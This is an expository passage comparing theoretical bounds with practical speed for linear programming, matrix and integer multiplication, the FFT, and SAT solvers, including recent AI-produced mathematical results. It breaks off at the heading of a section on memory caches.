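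Theorists had better reasons for excitement. Khachiyan had settled an open question, and his method, unlike simplex, can work without the full list of constraints. It needs only a subroutine that takes a point and either finds a constraint it violates or confirms that there is none. In 1981 Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver used this to prove that certain problems with exponentially many constraints have polynomial-time algorithms. Theorists still use the ellipsoid method in such proofs, then look for a faster algorithm to run.

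### Interior-point methods

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Laboratories published another polynomial-time method for linear programming, and this one led to software that competes with simplex. An interior-point method moves through the inside of the polyhedron. It adds a penalty for approaching the boundary, then gradually weakens the penalty so that the best point moves toward the optimal vertex. Each iteration solves one large system of linear equations, which solvers can do efficiently when most coefficients are zero.

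One standard version multiplies the gap between the current solution and the optimum by 1 − 0.4/√n at each iteration, where n is the number of inequalities. With 2,000 inequalities, reducing the gap by a factor of 100 million takes about 2,050 iterations. Real solvers usually need a few dozen, so the proved count is too high by a factor of perhaps 50. The bound from smoothed analysis of the simplex method is much further off, by a factor of a billion.

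Solvers take longer steps than this version does, which makes them faster in practice even though the best standard bound for longer steps grows with n rather than √n.

Khachiyan's ellipsoid method and Karmarkar's interior-point method both run in polynomial time, so users could not have chosen between them on that basis alone. With numbers put in, the formulas for their running times give tens of millions of steps for the ellipsoid method and about two thousand for the interior-point method. This ranks the two correctly, even though each interior-point step takes more computation.

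### Seven products instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two n × n matrices A and B, the standard method computes each of the n² entries of the product as a sum of n products, which takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that two 2 × 2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight:

- M₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- M₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
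- M₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- M₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- M₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- M₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Sums and differences of these give the four entries of the product. The top right entry, for example, is M₃ + M₅. The a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving the required a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

The formulas always keep the factor from A to the left of the factor from B, so they still hold when each entry is itself a matrix. One can therefore split each large matrix into four blocks, multiply the blocks with seven products, and compute each of those products the same way. An n × n matrix can be halved log₂n times, so the method uses 7^(log₂n) = n^(log₂7) multiplications, or about n^2.807. With eight products, the same calculation gives n³. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) states the general rule, which goes back to Strassen: a method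 that multiplies k × k matrices with r products gives an exponent of log r / log k.

Strassen's method uses fewer multiplications than the standard method but more additions. Shmuel Winograd later reduced its 18 additions and subtractions to 15. With Winograd's version, one round of splitting takes 1.75n³ + 2n² operations in total, against 2n³ − n² for the standard method, so it needs fewer operations for any matrix with more than 12 rows. On real machines, the crossover against a well-tuned standard routine is usually between about 500 and a few thousand rows, and the gain in that range is often only 10 to 20%. Much of the difference between the predicted and actual crossover comes from moving data in and out of memory, which the operation count leaves out.

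Strassen's method can also lose accuracy. Suppose a₁₁ and b₂₂ are both 10^10 while a₁₂ and b₁₂ are both 10^(−10). The top right entry should be 1 + 1 = 2, and the standard method gives 2. A computer that stores 16 significant digits rounds b₁₂ − b₂₂ to −10^10 and a₁₁ + a₁₂ to 10^10, so M₃ becomes −10^20, M₅ becomes 10^20, and Strassen's method gives 0. Many users can accept this error because it is tiny compared with the largest numbers in the matrices, but it is 100% of the entry's correct value.

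### Galactic algorithms

Researchers spent the next five decades lowering the exponent. Its smallest possible value, written ω, is at least 2, because the product has n² entries. By 2025 they had proved that ω is below 2.371339. According to Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, every improvement in the past 40 years had used the laser method, an indirect way of showing that fast algorithms exist.

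Nobody runs these algorithms. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan call such methods galactic algorithms because they would be useful only on inputs too large to exist on Earth. *What AI math is like* (vitalik, 2026) similarly defines them as algorithms with an impressive growth rate but constant factors so large that the growth rate does not matter at any practical size.

The current record shows where these constants come from. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof did not construct the algorithms explicitly, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) did so within weeks. Like Strassen, Pass gives a fixed recipe for multiplying v × v matrices with r products and applies it to blocks repeatedly. A suitable v and r exist for any exponent above 9/4, but v is enormous because each layer of encoding gains only a little,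 and it takes many layers to make up for fixed overheads, including a factor of 64 in each round. Rough arithmetic with Pass's formulas suggests that even an exponent of 2.5 would require a v with hundreds of digits. The recipe doesn't help with matrices smaller than v × v, so Pass describes the algorithm as still "galactic."

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. The result also shows that multiplying n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each n, however many additions the algorithm uses. For n = 1,000, this lower bound is 2.8 million, while the standard method uses a billion multiplications. The theorem therefore allows up to about a 350-fold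 reduction at that size, but doesn't provide a way to achieve it.

### What AI search has added

AI has also produced methods for multiplying small matrices, where constants matter more. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices can be encoded as a 16 × 16 × 16 array of numbers. Any way of writing this array as a sum of r simple arrays gives a method with r multiplications, so the search for an algorithm becomes a search for a short sum.

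Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 products. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly revise programs and keep those that score well, found a method that uses 48. This lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.7925. The original version used complex numbers, which are slower to multiply than real numbers, but researchers soon found versions without them, including the one in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025).

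The first program for the version without complex numbers needed 315 additions and other simple operations besides the 48 products. In a recursive method for 4 × 4 blocks with *r* products and *a* other operations, the constant in front of the leading term is 1 + *a*/(*r* − 16), which is 10.84 for this program. For Strassen's method with Winograd's improvement, the constant is 6. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) reduced the 315 operations to 204. They lowered the constant further by converting the matrices to a more convenient form before the recursion and back afterward, which also helps Strassen's method. The sizes in the last column are calculated from the leading terms alone.

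| Version | Constant with 48 products | Constant for Strassen–Winograd | Rows at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 10.84 | 6 | about 2 × 10^17 |
| 204 other operations | 7.38 | 6 | about 1 million |
| Both with conversion | 5.67 | 5 | about 4,500 |

These crossing points are very sensitive to the constants, because the two exponents differ by only 0.015. Dumas and colleagues mention a tuned version of Strassen–Winograd with a constant of 5.73, which would move the crossing point in the second row from 1 million to 24 million. The saving beyond the crossing point is also small, and even the best version saves less than 5% on matrices with 100,000 rows. Still, work on the constants brought the crossing point down from an impractically large size to an ordinary one in little more than a year.

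Dupont and colleagues used AlphaEvolve for the opposite purpose, to improve the exponent regardless of constants. Together with other optimization techniques, it lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Even if the old and new algorithms had identical constants, the new one would halve the work only once matrices had about 10^1858 rows. OpenAI's bound of 9/4 beat this record within two months.

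### Multiplying whole numbers

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² multiplications of single digits. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found that splitting the numbers in half requires three products instead of four. For 1234 × 5678, the three products are:

- 12 × 56 = 672
- 34 × 78 = 2,652
- (12 + 34) × (56 + 78) = 6,164

Subtracting the first two products from the third gives 2,840, which is the sum of the cross products 12 × 78 and 34 × 56. The answer is 672 × 10,000 + 2,840 × 100 + 2,652 = 7,006,652. Splitting repeatedly gives a running time with an exponent of log₂3, or about 1.585.

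Faster methods use the Fourier transform, which turns a list of N numbers into N weighted sums of them. vitalik works through the same multiplication this way. Treating the digits as polynomial coefficients and multiplying the polynomials gives the column totals 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. A polynomial's values at enough points determine its coefficients, and the value of a product at any point is the product of the two values, so the method transforms both lists of digits into values at eight points, multiplies the eight pairs, and transforms back. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 337, which loses nothing because no column total can exceed 4 × 9 × 9 = 324. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, computes this transform in about N·log N operations instead of N².

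In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Strassen used this idea to multiply n-bit numbers in O(n·log n·log log n) steps. Martin Fürer improved the bound slightly in 2007, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven announced an O(n·log n) method in 2019. The table gives each formula's value for billion-bit numbers, taking the hidden constants as 1 and logarithms to base 2.

| Method | Formula | Steps for a billion bits |
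|---|---|---|
| School method | n² | 10^18 |
| Karatsuba | n^1.585 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| Schönhage–Strassen | n·log n·log log n | 1.5 × 10^11 |
| Harvey–van der Hoeven | n·log n | 3.0 × 10^10 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | n·(log n)^(1 − 2^(−182)) | 3.0 × 10^10 |

Programmers use the first three. According to Henry (2025), Karatsuba's method becomes faster than the school method for numbers near 10^96, which have about 97 digits. In GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, the tuned code for the school method usually remains faster up to several hundred digits. GMP then uses Karatsuba's method and related methods, and switches to a version of Schönhage–Strassen at roughly 100,000 digits.

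Even with equal constants, Harvey and van der Hoeven's method would be at most about five times faster than Schönhage–Strassen at a billion bits. The constants are far from equal, and the new part of the algorithm applies only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits, where the exponent is about 7 × 10^38. Below that size, the algorithm uses an older method. The threshold marks where the proof starts to work, so a variant might be faster at smaller sizes, but nobody has found one that is faster at a practical size. Lemire (2019) objected that Harvey and van der Hoeven could not tell from their paper how long their method would take on 1,024-byte numbers, or whether it would beat GMP. His objection fairly describes what a big-O bound leaves out, but they had set out to reach, and did reach, the growth rate that Schönhage and Strassen conjectured in 1971 to be optimal.

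### Below n log n

That conjecture was wrong. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-written mathematical results, including methods for integer multiplication and the Fourier transform that each take slightly fewer than n·log n steps. The bound for multiplication is O(n·(log n)^(1−ε)) with ε = 2^(−182), so the exponent of the logarithm starts with 54 nines after the decimal point.

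Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls this both "utterly ridiculous" and an enormous improvement. It seemed ridiculous because n·log n was widely believed to be optimal. Most of the other remarkable results in the release were at least supposed to be true, Harvey writes, but "This one was not." The improvement is enormous in terms of growth rates, because each earlier one, including Harvey's own, had gained less than a factor of log log n, which any fixed positive power of log n eventually exceeds. But with equal constants, the new method would not halve the work until numbers reached 2^(2^(2^182)) bits. For a billion bits, it would save less than one step in 10^54.

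The Fourier transform result of November 24, 2026, is a much larger change. OpenAI proved that the transform can be computed in about N·√(log N) operations, and that no method can do substantially better. Both bounds hold for linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two available values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that the saving on a million samples is at most a factor of four to five, ignoring constants, because √(log N) is only about 4.5. OpenAI's paper contains no implementation and no explicit constants. In *Faster Fourier Transform* (2026), the applied mathematician John D. Cook had described the October version as faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense."

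Engineers have gained more speed without changing the growth rate of the running time. *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) reorganized an FFT-based calculation to suit graphics processors, and the result ran up to 7.93 times faster than the version in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

Theorems supported the old belief about the Fourier transform, but they had preconditions. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that N·log N operations are necessary if no weight in the circuit is larger than 1 in absolute value. His argument implies that any circuit that beats N·log N by more than a constant factor must use weights that exceed any fixed limit as N grows. Large weights can magnify rounding errors, so the precondition may matter in practice as well as in the proof.

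For integer multiplication and for ω = 2, the belief had no comparable proof behind it and rested largely on experts' failure to find anything better. The new results are strong evidence against trusting that kind of reasoning about what algorithms can do. They are much weaker evidence against using the FFT or Strassen's method. People chose those methods for their speed on real machines, which the new results do not change.

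### Whether galactic ideas become practical

Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but thinks that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands mathematical progress. Aaronson has "no doubt" that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in all sorts of new ways, some of them practical.

Several of the older algorithms support this reply. Many people dismissed Strassen's method as impractical for years, but it is now a reasonable choice for some large matrices. Schönhage–Strassen became useful as people began to calculate with numbers long enough to need it, such as when computing millions of digits of pi. The ellipsoid method remained slow, but Khachiyan's theorem encouraged people to look for better polynomial-time methods, and Karmarkar published one five years later.

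None of these examples shows a galactic algorithm becoming practical, though. Strassen's method saves operations from 13 rows up, and Schönhage–Strassen becomes worthwhile at around 100,000 digits. These algorithms needed better programs, larger inputs or both, and the inputs always fit in a computer. The ellipsoid method is still too slow for ordinary linear programs after 47 years, and no usable program has come from the descendants of the laser method in about 40. The 48-product method gives the most reason for optimism, since its crossing point fell by more than 13 powers of ten, but it started from a recipe for 4 × 4 blocks, which left only the additions to improve.

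Growth in data cannot make the truly galactic methods practical. If the longest numbers that people multiply doubled in length every year, they would reach Harvey and van der Hoeven's threshold in about 7 × 10^38 years. A practical benefit would have to come from reusing their idea in an algorithm with far smaller constants. In one important new use, OpenAI's October method for integer multiplication builds directly on the idea, but that method is galactic too.

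## SAT solvers: an NP-complete problem solved every day

The ellipsoid method and the galactic algorithms have good bounds but run too slowly to use. SAT solvers, by contrast, are useful even though the problem they solve, Boolean satisfiability, is NP-complete. Engineers run them daily on formulas from chip and software design, some with millions of variables. Theorists correctly predicted that the solvers would fail on several kinds of formula, but they have had much more trouble explaining why the solvers succeed on so many others.

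### What NP-completeness asserts

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Solvers normally take the formula as a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or negated variables with "or" (∨ stands for "or" and ¬ for "not"). An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one part of every clause true.

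Suppose someone must choose which of six software packages, A to F, to install. Each package has a variable that is true if the package is installed, and the choice must satisfy six rules.

| No. | Rule | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C together require D | ¬A ∨ ¬C ∨ D |
| 2 | D requires E | ¬D ∨ E |
| 3 | A, D and E cannot all go in | ¬A ∨ ¬D ∨ ¬E |
| 4 | At least one of C and F goes in | C ∨ F |
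| 5 | F requires C or D | C ∨ D ∨ ¬F |
| 6 | At least one of B and F goes in | B ∨ F |

Six variables have 64 possible assignments, so one could try them all. A million variables have about 10^301,030.

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Cook's theorem does not identify which formulas will be slow for a given algorithm or establish how common they are. Size alone does not make a formula hard. If every clause contains at least one variable without a negation, making all the variables true satisfies the formula, even if it has a billion clauses.

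Many people treated NP-completeness as a reason to give up on large instances. In a handbook chapter on SAT solvers, Gomes and colleagues remarked that the standard approach in computer science was still largely to avoid anything non-polynomial. Lipton (2009), in *SAT Solvers*, complained that students learn that exponential algorithms are "bad." But Cook's theorem makes a good solver more valuable, because its proof shows how to translate any problem with quickly checkable solutions into a SAT formula, so one program can serve chip designers, schedulers and biologists.

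### Conflict-driven clause learning by hand

Almost all leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the late 1990s. On the package formula, a CDCL solver might begin by guessing that A goes in, then B, then C. Each guess is called a decision. With A and C in, rule 1 forces D in, and then rule 2 forces E in. These forced steps are called propagation. A, D and E are now all in, which violates rule 3. This violation is called a conflict.

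The solver then works out why. D brings in E, and A, D and E cannot go together, so A and D cannot go together. This gives a new clause:

- Clause 7: ¬A ∨ ¬D

B had nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver jumps back past C and B to the point where it had decided only on A. Clause 7 now forces D out, rule 1 forces C out, and rule 4 forces F in. But F requires C or D, so rule 5 fails. Only the decision on A contributed to this second conflict, so the solver learns the clause ¬A and leaves A out for good. It can then put B and C in and leave everything else out, which satisfies all six rules.

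When the older DPLL method, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, reaches a dead end, it goes back only to the latest decision and doesn't record what caused the dead end. With the same order of decisions, it would reach four dead ends before reversing its decision on A, because it would repeat the whole search with B out.

Solvers also restart from time to time, dropping all current decisions but keeping the learned clauses. When they decide again, they favor variables from recent conflicts. If the solver had restarted after its first conflict, it might have begun with D. Clause 7 would then have forced A out, rule 2 would have forced E in, and deciding to put F in would have completed the solution. A third improvement speeds up propagation, which takes up much of the running time. A clause cannot force anything until all but one of its parts are false, so solvers watch only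 two parts of each clause.

### The measured record

Moshe Vardi, editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, wrote there in 2014 that solvers "routinely solve industrial SAT instances with millions of variables." Part of this progress came from faster computers. To compare the contributions of hardware and software, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, 2020) ran old solvers on a 2019 computer and new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the number of formulas each solver solved on each computer.

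| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers solved an average of 53 formulas on the old computer and 80 on the new one. The new solvers averaged 94 on the old computer, so twenty years of better software helped somewhat more than twenty years of better hardware. The new solvers on the new computer averaged 191. If we instead count every formula that at least one solver in a group solved, the old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old computer tie at 124.

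The choice of formulas probably favored the new solvers. The set came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used it to tune their programs. Fichte and colleagues also had to leave out many recent formulas because they were too large for the old computer. Donald Knuth wrote a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver in the same style, which allows a cleaner comparison of the algorithms. On the 2019 computer, the DPLL solver solved four formulas and the CDCL solver solved 98.

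*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of 26 sequential solvers solved 327 of 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. The best parallel solver solved 337 with a limit of 1,000 seconds. In the 2026 competition, the sequential winner solved 276 formulas from a new set, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes. The parallel solver Mallob solved 300 on 32 cores in up to 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores in up to 200 seconds each. It had five times as much computing available per formula on 800 cores but solved only one more. Coordinating 800 cores wastes some of that computing, but the result also suggests that the remaining formulas would take far more computing to solve.

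These numbers don't measure how often solvers succeed in practical use. Under the 2026 rules of the SAT Competition, each team submits 20 new formulas. For at least ten of them, MiniSat, an older solver, must fail to finish within a minute, and the team's own solver must finish within an hour. This excludes many trivial formulas and many hopelessly hard ones.

The answers are very reliable. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by going through the clauses. If a solver in the main track answers that no such assignment exists, it must supply a proof, and the formula counts as solved only if a separate program verifies the proof within the time limit. Such proofs can be enormous. *The (Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness of Theory for Satisfiability Solvers* (Buss, 2018) cites a 200-terabyte proof that settled a problem about Pythagorean triples.

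### Pigeons and the limits of resolution

When the solver learned clause 7, it combined rules 2 and 3. One contains E and the other ¬E, so whatever the value of E, the rest of at least one of them must hold. This step is called resolution:

from (E ∨ X) and (¬E ∨ Y), derive (X ∨ Y)

A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated resolution can produce an empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. CDCL derives its learned clauses by resolution, so its run on an unsatisfiable formula yields a resolution proof of similar length. If a formula has only long resolution proofs, every CDCL run on it is long, whatever decisions the solver makes.

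In 1985 Armin Haken proved that such formulas exist and gave a simple family of them. The formula for n holes encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have a hole without sharing. For 11 pigeons and ten holes, it has 110 variables (one for each pigeon and hole) and 561 clauses, of which 11 give every pigeon a hole and 550 keep two pigeons out of the same one. A person sees at once that the formula is unsatisfiable, but Haken showed that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. Plain CDCL solvers stall on these formulas at no more than a few hundred variables.

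This forecast succeeded because Haken's theorem is much more specific than Cook's. It names the formulas, does not depend on P ≠ NP, and covers every possible run. (Klee and Minty also named their linear programs, but a different pivot rule could solve those quickly.)

Haken's theorem applies only to solvers that reason by resolution alone. Linear inequalities give a short proof: adding the inequalities for the pigeons shows that at least n + 1 places are occupied, while adding those for the holes shows that at most n are. Theorists have known for decades that proof systems based on linear inequalities can be exponentially stronger than resolution, but Buss reported in 2018 that solver developers had not managed to use them more effectively than CDCL. Exploiting symmetry has proved more useful. Since the pigeons are interchangeable, a solver that has ruled out one arrangement need not try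 the same arrangement with two pigeons swapped. The program Satsuma detects such symmetries and adds clauses to exclude the duplicates, which goes beyond resolution. The winners of both the main and parallel tracks in 2026 included it.

### Random and cryptographic formulas

Random formulas provide another successful prediction. In random 3-SAT, one fixes n variables and draws m clauses, each with three variables chosen at random and a coin toss to decide whether to negate each one. The important number is the ratio r = m/n. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

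2^n · (7/8)^m

This average shrinks toward zero if r is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, so formulas above that ratio are almost never satisfiable. The change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas actually occurs at a lower ratio. Slightly below 5.19, a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions, which keeps the average high even though most formulas have none. In experiments, the change occurs at about 4.27, and statistical physicists calculated about 4.267.

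Nobody proved until 2026 that every clause length has a fixed threshold. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, credits the proof first to Carenini and shortly afterward to OpenAI's internal model. Earlier theorems had not ruled out that the location of the change keeps drifting as n grows. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, then proved that the threshold for three-variable clauses is at most 4.26679, in agreement with the physicists' prediction, but they did not prove the matching lower bound.

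Solvers take longest near the threshold of 4.27, where a formula has few solutions or none. Solutions are plentiful well below it, and contradictions appear after a few decisions far above it. A solver that handles chip-design formulas with millions of variables can fail on a random formula near the threshold with several hundred. Theory accounts for much of this. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that random formulas with a fixed ratio high enough to make them unsatisfiable almost always require resolution proofs of exponential length. Haken's argument about CDCL runs therefore applies to nearly all of these formulas. It does not apply to satisfiable ones. Lipton mentions that a different method, survey propagation, can find solutions to random formulas with more than a million clauses, though it cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

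Formulas from cryptography also remain hard. One can write the circuit of a cipher such as AES as clauses, fix the variables for a known message and its encrypted form, and have a solver look for the key. Lipton pointed out that solvers do not break AES this way, even though its circuit is very orderly. This is hardly surprising, since cryptographers select ciphers that resist every attack they know of. But it means that orderly structure cannot explain why a formula is easy, at least without a more exact description of the order required.

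### Testing explanations on 766 circuits

Vardi wrote in 2014 that worst-case analysis "sheds very little light on the behavior of algorithms on real-life instances" and that nobody understood why the solvers' rules of thumb worked so well. Buss likewise wrote in 2018, "We have no good understanding of why CDCL Sat Solvers can be so effective." By then theorists had proved that CDCL with restarts can match any resolution proof if it makes the right decisions. Buss did not think this explained CDCL's success, because the theorem does not show how to find those decisions. Finding a shortest resolution proof is NP-hard.

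A useful explanation would identify a quantity, measured on the formula, that is small when solvers are fast and large when they are slow. Researchers can judge a candidate by whether it is small on real formulas, whether a small value guarantees speed, and whether it can be computed before running the solver.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues, including Vardi, built a good test for such candidates in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026). For each of 766 circuits from a hardware-checking competition, they wrote formulas to test whether the circuit could first go wrong at step 1, step 2 and so on up to step 100. Each further step adds another copy of the circuit, so the formulas grow steadily. They timed CaDiCaL with its main extras turned off, fitted curves to the times, and repeated the experiment with a DPLL solver.

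| Best-fitting growth | Circuits, CDCL | Circuits, DPLL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

These labels describe only the range that the solver could reach in the time allowed, and the running time for a circuit labeled linear could become exponential beyond it. Still, the common claim that industrial formulas are simply easy is wrong, because CDCL's running time already grew exponentially for almost a fifth of the circuits. An explanation therefore has to distinguish the 333 circuits from the 148, not just industrial formulas from random ones. The number of clauses per variable, which matters so much for random formulas, can't explain the difference because it was about the same in both groups.

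**Backdoors.** A backdoor is a set of variables such that, whatever values one gives them, the rest of the formula becomes easy. A small one does guarantee speed for anyone who knows it, since a backdoor of 20 variables leaves about a million easy formulas to solve. But a backdoor of 1,000 variables leaves 10^301. Singh, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, review earlier measurements and conclude that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, whose size correlates only weakly with running time. Finding the smallest backdoor is also a hard problem in general. (Zhang and colleagues did not measure backdoors on their circuits, and relied on the same earlier work.)

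**Treewidth** measures how far the connections among a formula's variables depart from a tree. A long chain in which each variable shares clauses only with its neighbors has treewidth 1, and a formula in which every pair of variables shares a clause has the largest possible treewidth. An algorithm can solve a formula of treewidth w in time exponential in w but only linear in the formula's length. Unlike CDCL, this algorithm works through the formula piece by piece and tabulates the possibilities at each boundary.

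Singh and colleagues give circuit formulas as an example of formulas with large treewidth, while Zhang and colleagues say circuit formulas have small treewidth. Both can be right if the width depends on the circuit but not on the number of steps. A circuit of width 500 would then have the same width at step 100 as at step 10, and the tabulating algorithm would take linear time with a constant of around 2^500. In any case, treewidth cannot explain the measurements, because it predicts linear growth for all 766 circuits. Its advantage is that one can read a suitable arrangement of the variables directly from the steps.

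Most industrial formulas have community structure, meaning that their variables form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. Programs can estimate the strength of this clustering, called modularity, fairly quickly, and several studies found that it correlates with solver speed. But high modularity doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy to solve. A formula made of a hundred separate copies of a pigeonhole formula is almost perfectly clustered, yet the solver still has to refute one whole copy, because clauses from different copies share no variables and resolution can never combine them. Zhang and colleagues found high modularity in both the linear and the exponential groups.

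### Proofdoors

Singh and colleagues propose a measure based on how a solver could reason. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that two circuits for adding numbers, one computing a + b and the other b + a, always agree. A formula saying that their outputs differ should be unsatisfiable. One can prove this digit by digit. If the carries into a position are equal, then the output digits and the carries out are equal too. Each step needs only one fact from the step before it, that the carries agree.

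A proofdoor generalizes this. It splits an unsatisfiable formula into k chunks and gives a summary after each chunk except the last. Each summary must follow from the previous summary and the current chunk, use only variables that also occur in later chunks, and contradict the chunks still to come. (Logicians call such a summary an interpolant.) Three further numbers describe its size. The largest summary has c clauses, each clause in a summary depends on at most s clauses of the previous one, and each chunk has pathwidth at most w. Pathwidth resembles treewidth but measures the distance from a line. Singh and colleagues prove that the formula then has a resolution proof of size

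O(n · 3^(w+s) · k · c)

where n is the number of variables. A proofdoor counts as small if c and k grow no faster than n, and w and s no faster than log n, which makes the bound polynomial. Polynomial does not mean practical. With a million variables, hidden constants of 1, c = k = n and w = s = log₂n, the bound is about 10^37. It becomes far smaller if w and s stay constant, as they do in the proofdoor that Singh and colleagues construct for floating-point addition, the kind of arithmetic that computers use for decimals.

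The size of the summaries depends on where one cuts the formula. A formula asserting that xy and yx can differ has a small proofdoor, but if one of the cuts isolates a multiplication circuit, the summary at that cut needs at least 2^n clauses for n-digit binary numbers, or about 1.8 × 10^19 for 64-digit numbers.

A small proofdoor also does not guarantee that a real solver will be fast. The theorem about CDCL shows only that a short run exists for an idealized solver that restarts after every conflict, never deletes a clause, and can make the best decision every time. So Zhang and colleagues checked whether CaDiCaL finds such runs. They computed proofdoors for as many circuits as they could, with one chunk per step, and tested whether the solver's learned clauses came to have the same effect as each summary, in the right order. They used three kinds of summary: the strongest possible, the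 weakest possible, and one that a program called iZ3 extracted from a proof. They could compute the weakest for the fewest circuits, and the table covers the other two.

| Summaries and growth of solving time | Circuits | In order | Not fully in order | Test timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iZ3, linear | 242 | 102 | 31 | 109 |
| iZ3, exponential | 71 | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| Strongest, linear | 60 | 41 | 7 | 12 |
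| Strongest, exponential | 28 | 3 | 1 | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning in order is much more common in the linear group. This is true if timeouts are included, with 68% against 11% for the strongest summaries. Among tests that finished, the figures are 85% and 75%, and the second is based on only four circuits. The iZ3 results support the conclusion better, at 77% against 39%. The sizes of the summaries are clearer evidence. They usually stayed bounded on linear circuits and grew exponentially on most exponential ones. On one circuit, both the solving time and the size of the proofdoors grew exponentially over odd numbers of steps and linearly over even numbers.

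In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues took formulas from the linear group, shuffled the order of the clauses and variables in each file, and occasionally swapped a variable with its negation. None of this changes the underlying problem, yet solving took more than eight times as long on average. Shuffling also leaves treewidth, modularity, the smallest backdoor and the existence of a small proofdoor unchanged, so none of these can explain the slowdown. The order in which engineers' tools write the variables evidently helps the solver find a good sequence of decisions.

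Proofdoors have changed the situation that Vardi and Buss described, because they provide a measure that has a theorem behind it and roughly tracks the solver's behavior on a large set of industrial formulas. The explanation is still partial. It covers only unsatisfiable formulas, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on the linear and exponential groups but not on the 268 circuits in between. It is also no use for prediction, because computing a proofdoor is NP-hard and often takes longer than solving the formula, and a user who knew that a formula had one would already know that it was unsatisfiable.

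### Designs that suit the solver

Some of the solvers' success may come from their users. Lipton reports a suggestion by the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian that chip designers will revise a design the solver cannot handle until the check succeeds. Formulas that are too hard for solvers then disappear from practice, which makes solvers look better than they are. A reader of Lipton's article added that programmers usually have a simple reason in mind why their program works, so a short proof is likely to exist. The complexity theorist Paul Beame replied that correct systems are often easy to verify and that the real difficulty comes from systems with bugs.

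No measurement of this effect is available, but it would limit what one can infer from the record. Decades of success with chip designs are stronger evidence about formulas from people who had solvers in mind, or at least had a reason to expect a proof, than about formulas from a new source. The only reliable test for formulas from a new source is to run a solver with a time limit. If the solver times out, the user has lost some computing time and learned nothing about whether the formula is satisfiable.

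## Memory caches: the cost that step counts leave out

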